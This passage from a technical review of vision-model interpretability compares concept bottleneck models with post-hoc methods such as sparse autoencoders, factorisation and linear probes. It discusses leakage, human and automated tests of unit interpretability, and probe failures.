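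In a later defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts these risks as legitimate but argues that they aren't specific to concept units, because any neural network can learn shortcuts, such as recognising a hospital's scanner. That is true, but people may trust a model more if its concepts look right, and a shortcut hidden behind a correct concept is harder to notice.

### What each side can answer

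Critics of this defence can reply that low accuracy is useful information. When a leak-free model identifies only 47.6% of birds, its designers learn that 22 concepts aren't enough. The hybrid hides that gap. On at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid was right and the leak-free model was wrong. The concepts alone probably can't explain those correct answers, so someone who checks only the concepts would miss what decided them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still treats leakage as a fault to test for, and reports that label-free bottlenecks leak strongly because their final layer reads information about the class from graded concept values.

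Defenders can reply that a leak-free model explains no more than the hybrid does. Both have the same 22 concepts, and the leak-free model misidentifies the species of more than half of the birds. People who need accuracy would probably replace it with an ordinary network that has no concepts to inspect or correct. Removing leakage is also hard, as the small effect of the information-bottleneck penalty on photographs shows.

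The two sides disagree less about design than about principle. Almudévar and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding an unnamed unit for whatever the concepts miss, so that the named units need not hold extra information. This is essentially a hybrid bottleneck with the information-bottleneck penalty on its named units. It could make the names accurate and the corrections safer, but the unnamed unit would still need explaining and could still fail on new data.

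## Human tests of units, and the alternative of finding concepts after training

An unnamed unit is useful only if someone can work out what it responds to. Purity and leakage scores can't test this, because they only compare units with labels. A more direct test is to show people images that activate a unit and check whether they can predict which other images will activate it.

### Predicting what activates a unit

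Borowski and colleagues introduced the standard version of this test in 2021. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that barely activate it on the other. Two new images appear between them, and the participant must pick the one that activates the unit more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The choice is easy if all nine strong images show wheels, but the participant can only guess if the images have nothing visible in common. A unit that responds to both wheels and cats' faces could also score well, because either kind of new image would have matches among the nine. So the test measures whether people can recognise what a unit responds to, not whether it responds to only one thing.

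In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test on nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014 with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Most were trained on about a million images, but two were trained on 400 million. The team drew 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit, which gave about 76,000 usable responses.

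People were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. None of the newer or larger networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Synthetic images, optimised to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped people less than photographs did.

These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the new images were among those in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme new images, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though participants saw the same reference images as before. People may therefore recognise what a unit's strongest images have in common and still not know how it responds to most others. This is a reason to distrust any description of a unit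 based on its top ten images.

The team also looked for properties that made some units easier than others. Units with a single compact peak of activity were not reliably easier, and neither were units that responded to few images. The first result casts some doubt on methods like the filter loss, which train filters to have such a peak, but none of the nine networks had been trained that way.

Participants can also choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new images does too, they can pick the other. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision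 transformer. In the 2023 test, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The transformer's score was therefore about 26 points above its new baseline and ResNet-50's about 23, which reverses their order, so small differences between networks in the original test mean little.

### Replacing the participants

Human tests are too expensive to run on every unit. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each new image, they take its average similarity to the strong reference images and subtract its average similarity to the weak ones. The difference between the two results gives the probability of a correct choice:

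p = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 0.16)

Δ₊ is the result for the strongly activating new image, Δ₋ is the result for the weakly activating one, and σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose the first image has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the second has 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ₊ is 0.2, Δ₋ is −0.1 and p is about 0.87. (This calculation divides by 0.16. The published formula multiplies by 0.16, but then no score could exceed 0.66, and the team reports scores of 0.99.) The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

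The score correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual units. Random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The team then used the score to choose, in each of two networks, the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest. Results from 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower (correlation about −0.5). Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units, some of which scored close to chance. Wider layers scored higher, as one would expect if concepts share units when a layer has too few of them.

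They also followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined, much as class selectivity does in Ranadive and colleagues' experiments. The team guesses that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. Even before training, the network scored above chance, because many of its units responded to colour. A high score can therefore come from a visual similarity unrelated to any concept a user cares about.

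A differentiable version of the score could be used as a training loss that rewards understandable units without needing concept labels. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this promising, but warn that networks could learn to score well while remaining hard for people to understand. The score also uses the weakly activating images, so a network might score well through the same loophole as human participants.

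### Where a feature is, and what it is

To avoid the loophole, Colin and colleagues designed two tests without a choice between images. Participants see the images that activate a feature most, with heatmaps of where it responds, and a synthetic image. In the first test, they click where they expect the feature to respond in a new photograph. A click on a spot with average activity scores 50, and one on the strongest spot scores 100. In the second test, they describe the feature in their own words. One of the scores for this test measures how closely different people's descriptions agree.

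The team used 13,400 responses from 377 people to test features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. The first two networks in the table were trained on class labels. The others are foundation models, trained for general use.

| Network | Location score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
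| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, the ordinary network of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they located those features least accurately and agreed least about what they were. A person's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore poor evidence that they do.

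Networks whose features responded in small, confined areas had better location scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between compactness and score. This seems to contradict the 2023 result that compact peaks don't make units easier to understand, but that result compares single units, most of them in convolutional networks, while the newer one compares averages for six transformers. It is still unclear whether training a filter to respond compactly makes it easier to understand.

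Colin and colleagues also argue that matching human concepts and being understandable don't always go together. Networks were easier to interpret when they agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as how alike two butterflies are, made no measurable difference. This evidence is indirect because it concerns whole networks, not whether a single feature matches a label. With only six networks and more than 20 correlations, some patterns could also be due to chance.

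Zhou and colleagues report more direct evidence from human ratings of AlexNet. Raters often found a unit interpretable but rejected its automatic concept label, so people can understand a unit that has no suitable label. Conversely, a polysemantic unit can count as a detector for one of its concepts but confuse people who look at its images.

### Human tests of networks trained for alignment

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a study in which people saw the ten images that most activated a unit and rated how well a description matched them, from 1 to 5. Each bottleneck unit was described by the concept it had been trained to detect. Bottleneck units averaged 3.91, compared with 3.65 for units of the ordinary network underneath. For bottleneck units, 76.4% of ratings were "agree" or higher, compared with 65.2% for ordinary units.

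This supports training units on concepts, but the advantage is modest. The result for ordinary units also depends on the quality of their descriptions, since a poor description can make a clear unit seem obscure. The ratings cover only the top ten images, so they can't show whether a "yellow legs" unit responds to the legs themselves. The tests by Yan and colleagues suggest that label-free units often respond to the wrong part of the image.

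The user study in *Show and Tell* (2025) tests separately whether a bottleneck unit's top images share any concept and whether that concept is the one the unit was trained for. A single rating would mix the two together. A polysemantic unit fails the first test, while a "boat" unit that has learned to detect water passes the first but fails the second.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable human test of whitened axes or part filters. Chen and colleagues interpreted the images themselves, as did the researchers who introduced the filter loss, so it is unclear whether someone who didn't know the intended concept would have described the images the same way. This is a serious gap, since the main reason for training such units is to let people understand them.

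### Directions instead of units

The alternative is to leave the network as it is and look for concepts along directions that combine several units. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, start from a single polysemantic unit. They collect the 100 images that activate it most, group those with similar activations across the whole layer, and discard small groups and outliers. The average activation of each remaining group, scaled to length 1, is a concept vector.

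One unit in a late layer of Inception V3, a convolutional network, responded to both apples and sports, and the method split it into one vector for each. Another unit responded to underwater scenes. Whether the method gave scuba divers a separate vector depended on how similar the team required images in a group to be. The method therefore can't determine how many concepts a unit contains.

Eight people, three of them experts, could always pick out an image that belonged to a different concept, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The test covered concepts from only eight units and did not compare them with the units themselves. The team also reports that images lay closer to their concept vector than to the unit's axis, but this is almost inevitable because the vector is the average of those images. The method also does not subtract the overall average first, so its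 vectors can share a large common part, which is the problem that whitening addresses.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) make the missing comparison in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They use non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image's activations as a sum of a few patterns, with no negative numbers allowed. Suppose a layer of three units responds with (2, 1, 0) to a car, (0, 1, 2) to snow and (2, 2, 2) to a car in snow. The second unit responds equally to cars and snow, so its value can't distinguish them. The method recovers (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) as the two patterns because, apart from changes of scale, any other pair would need negative numbers. Ruling out negative numbers avoids the rotation problem, which a search for uncorrelated directions can't do.

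For each of 80 units per network, the team took the unit's top 300 images, found ten patterns in the whole layer's activations, and kept the pattern that was most often strongest in those images. People then took the standard test with either the unit or the pattern. Because of the loophole, the team also ran a second version in which the weak reference images came from classes similar to those of the strong ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

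| Network | Weak reference images | Single units | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any class | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Similar classes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG-16 | Similar classes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Patterns were easier to recognise than units in all three experiments, and the difference was largest in the stricter test on ResNet-50. The patterns also affected the networks' predictions at least as much as the units did. However, each pattern is only the most common part of what its unit responds to, so it is simpler than the unit. Explaining everything that activates the unit would take several patterns.

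The team also measured how closely the patterns aligned with single units, on a scale from 0 (a pattern uses all units equally) to 1 (it uses only one). The average was 0.45 in VGG-16 and 0.40 in ResNet-50. In a layer of 512 units, a pattern spread evenly over about 166 units would score 0.45, and one spread over about 195 would score 0.40.

The two networks were about equally interpretable when judged by single units, but ResNet-50 was more interpretable when judged by patterns. The choice of test would also affect any comparison between ordinary networks and networks trained for alignment. Testing single units favours the trained network, because the ordinary one may represent the same concepts just as clearly along other directions.

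### Sparse autoencoders on convolutional networks

Sparse autoencoders have become the most common way to find such directions, but most of the research concerns language models and transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues tried them on two convolutional networks and evaluated the results with their automated score. In a layer of GoogLeNet that already scored 0.912, the autoencoders did not clearly help. In a layer of ResNet-50, they raised the score from 0.854 to as much as 0.922, using ten times as many features as the layer had units. An autoencoder therefore seems to help most where the original units are hard to interpret, but these results cover only two layers and no people checked them.

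An autoencoder's features also capture only part of the variation in a network's activations, between 71% and 90% in the six transformers that Colin and colleagues studied. When the team retrained each autoencoder from a different random start, only 50% to 84% of the features had a close match in the second set. The features a user sees therefore depend partly on chance, though leaving out the unstable ones hardly changed the human scores.

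### Probes that miss their concept

Someone who already knows which concept to look for can train a probe, a linear classifier that separates the network's activations for images with the concept from those for images without it. The probe's weights define a direction for the concept. Users usually trust this direction if the probe is accurate on new images. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested whether accuracy justifies this trust, using ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object.

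They first trained an ordinary probe for each concept, such as "horse", on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing a horse, and trained a second probe with only these images as positive examples. Averaged over all concepts, the second probes detected the real objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

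The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same setting. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that accompany the concept. But the mistakes may also include things that resemble the concept. If many of the false horses are cows, the second probe can learn to detect legs and fur, which are among the features a horse detector should also use. The experiment shows that an accurate probe may have missed the concept, but it doesn't show that most of the probe's accuracy comes from the background.

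A second experiment addresses the background directly by placing cut-out objects in random scenes. The table gives percentages, and its last column is the share of the evidence for the concept that lies on the object.

| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy, random scenes | Evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Same weights at every position | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
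| Outlines and same weights | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |

Ordinary probes did barely better than guessing when the background was no longer a useful cue. Probes trained to outline the object lost much less accuracy, but they were far less accurate than ordinary probes on normal photographs. Some of the drop may be due to the unnatural appearance of the edited images. The ordinary probes also had so few training images that they could separate every training set perfectly, so many directions would have fitted equally well, and their accuracy improved with more examples.

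The directions found by the probes could affect the network's class scores. When the team moved activations along the direction for "dog", the scores of dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most unrelated classes. This effect disappeared in several late layers, so a direction that predicts a concept may have little to do with how the network uses it.

### What each route can promise

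A post-hoc method needs no retraining and does not affect the network's accuracy. A hospital can apply one to a network it already uses, and can later look for another concept without changing any predictions. Sparse autoencoders and factorisation can also find concepts that nobody thought to label.

But a post-hoc method can only find what the network has already learned. In the bird experiments by Koh and colleagues, probes on an ordinary network detected attributes much less accurately than bottleneck units did. Without training on the attributes, the network either lacked some of this information or held it in a form that a linear probe couldn't decode.

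Finding a direction for "airplane" also doesn't stop information about airplanes from reaching the prediction along other directions. Restricting that information requires changing the network, as bottlenecks and class-specific gates do. Even then, graded bottleneck units can leak information, and a whitened layer still has hundreds of unlabelled axes.

Training a unit to represent a concept doesn't prevent it from responding to things that often appear with that concept either. A unit meant to detect horses can learn to detect pastures instead, just as a probe can.

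Few experiments compare the two routes directly. The whitened axes of Chen and colleagues mostly ranked images better than post-hoc concept vectors, in a comparison that favoured whitening. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) reports a more mixed result for a bottleneck that discovers its own concepts during training. On artificial images with five concepts, it classified 83.5% correctly, compared with 65.2% for concepts found by k-means, a standard clustering method. But the k-means concepts scored higher on purity, the paper's measure of whether a concept sticks to one kind of thing (0.724 against 0.453). There seems to be no study in which people judge whitened axes, part filters or bottleneck units alongside sparse-autoencoder features from an equally accurate ordinary network.
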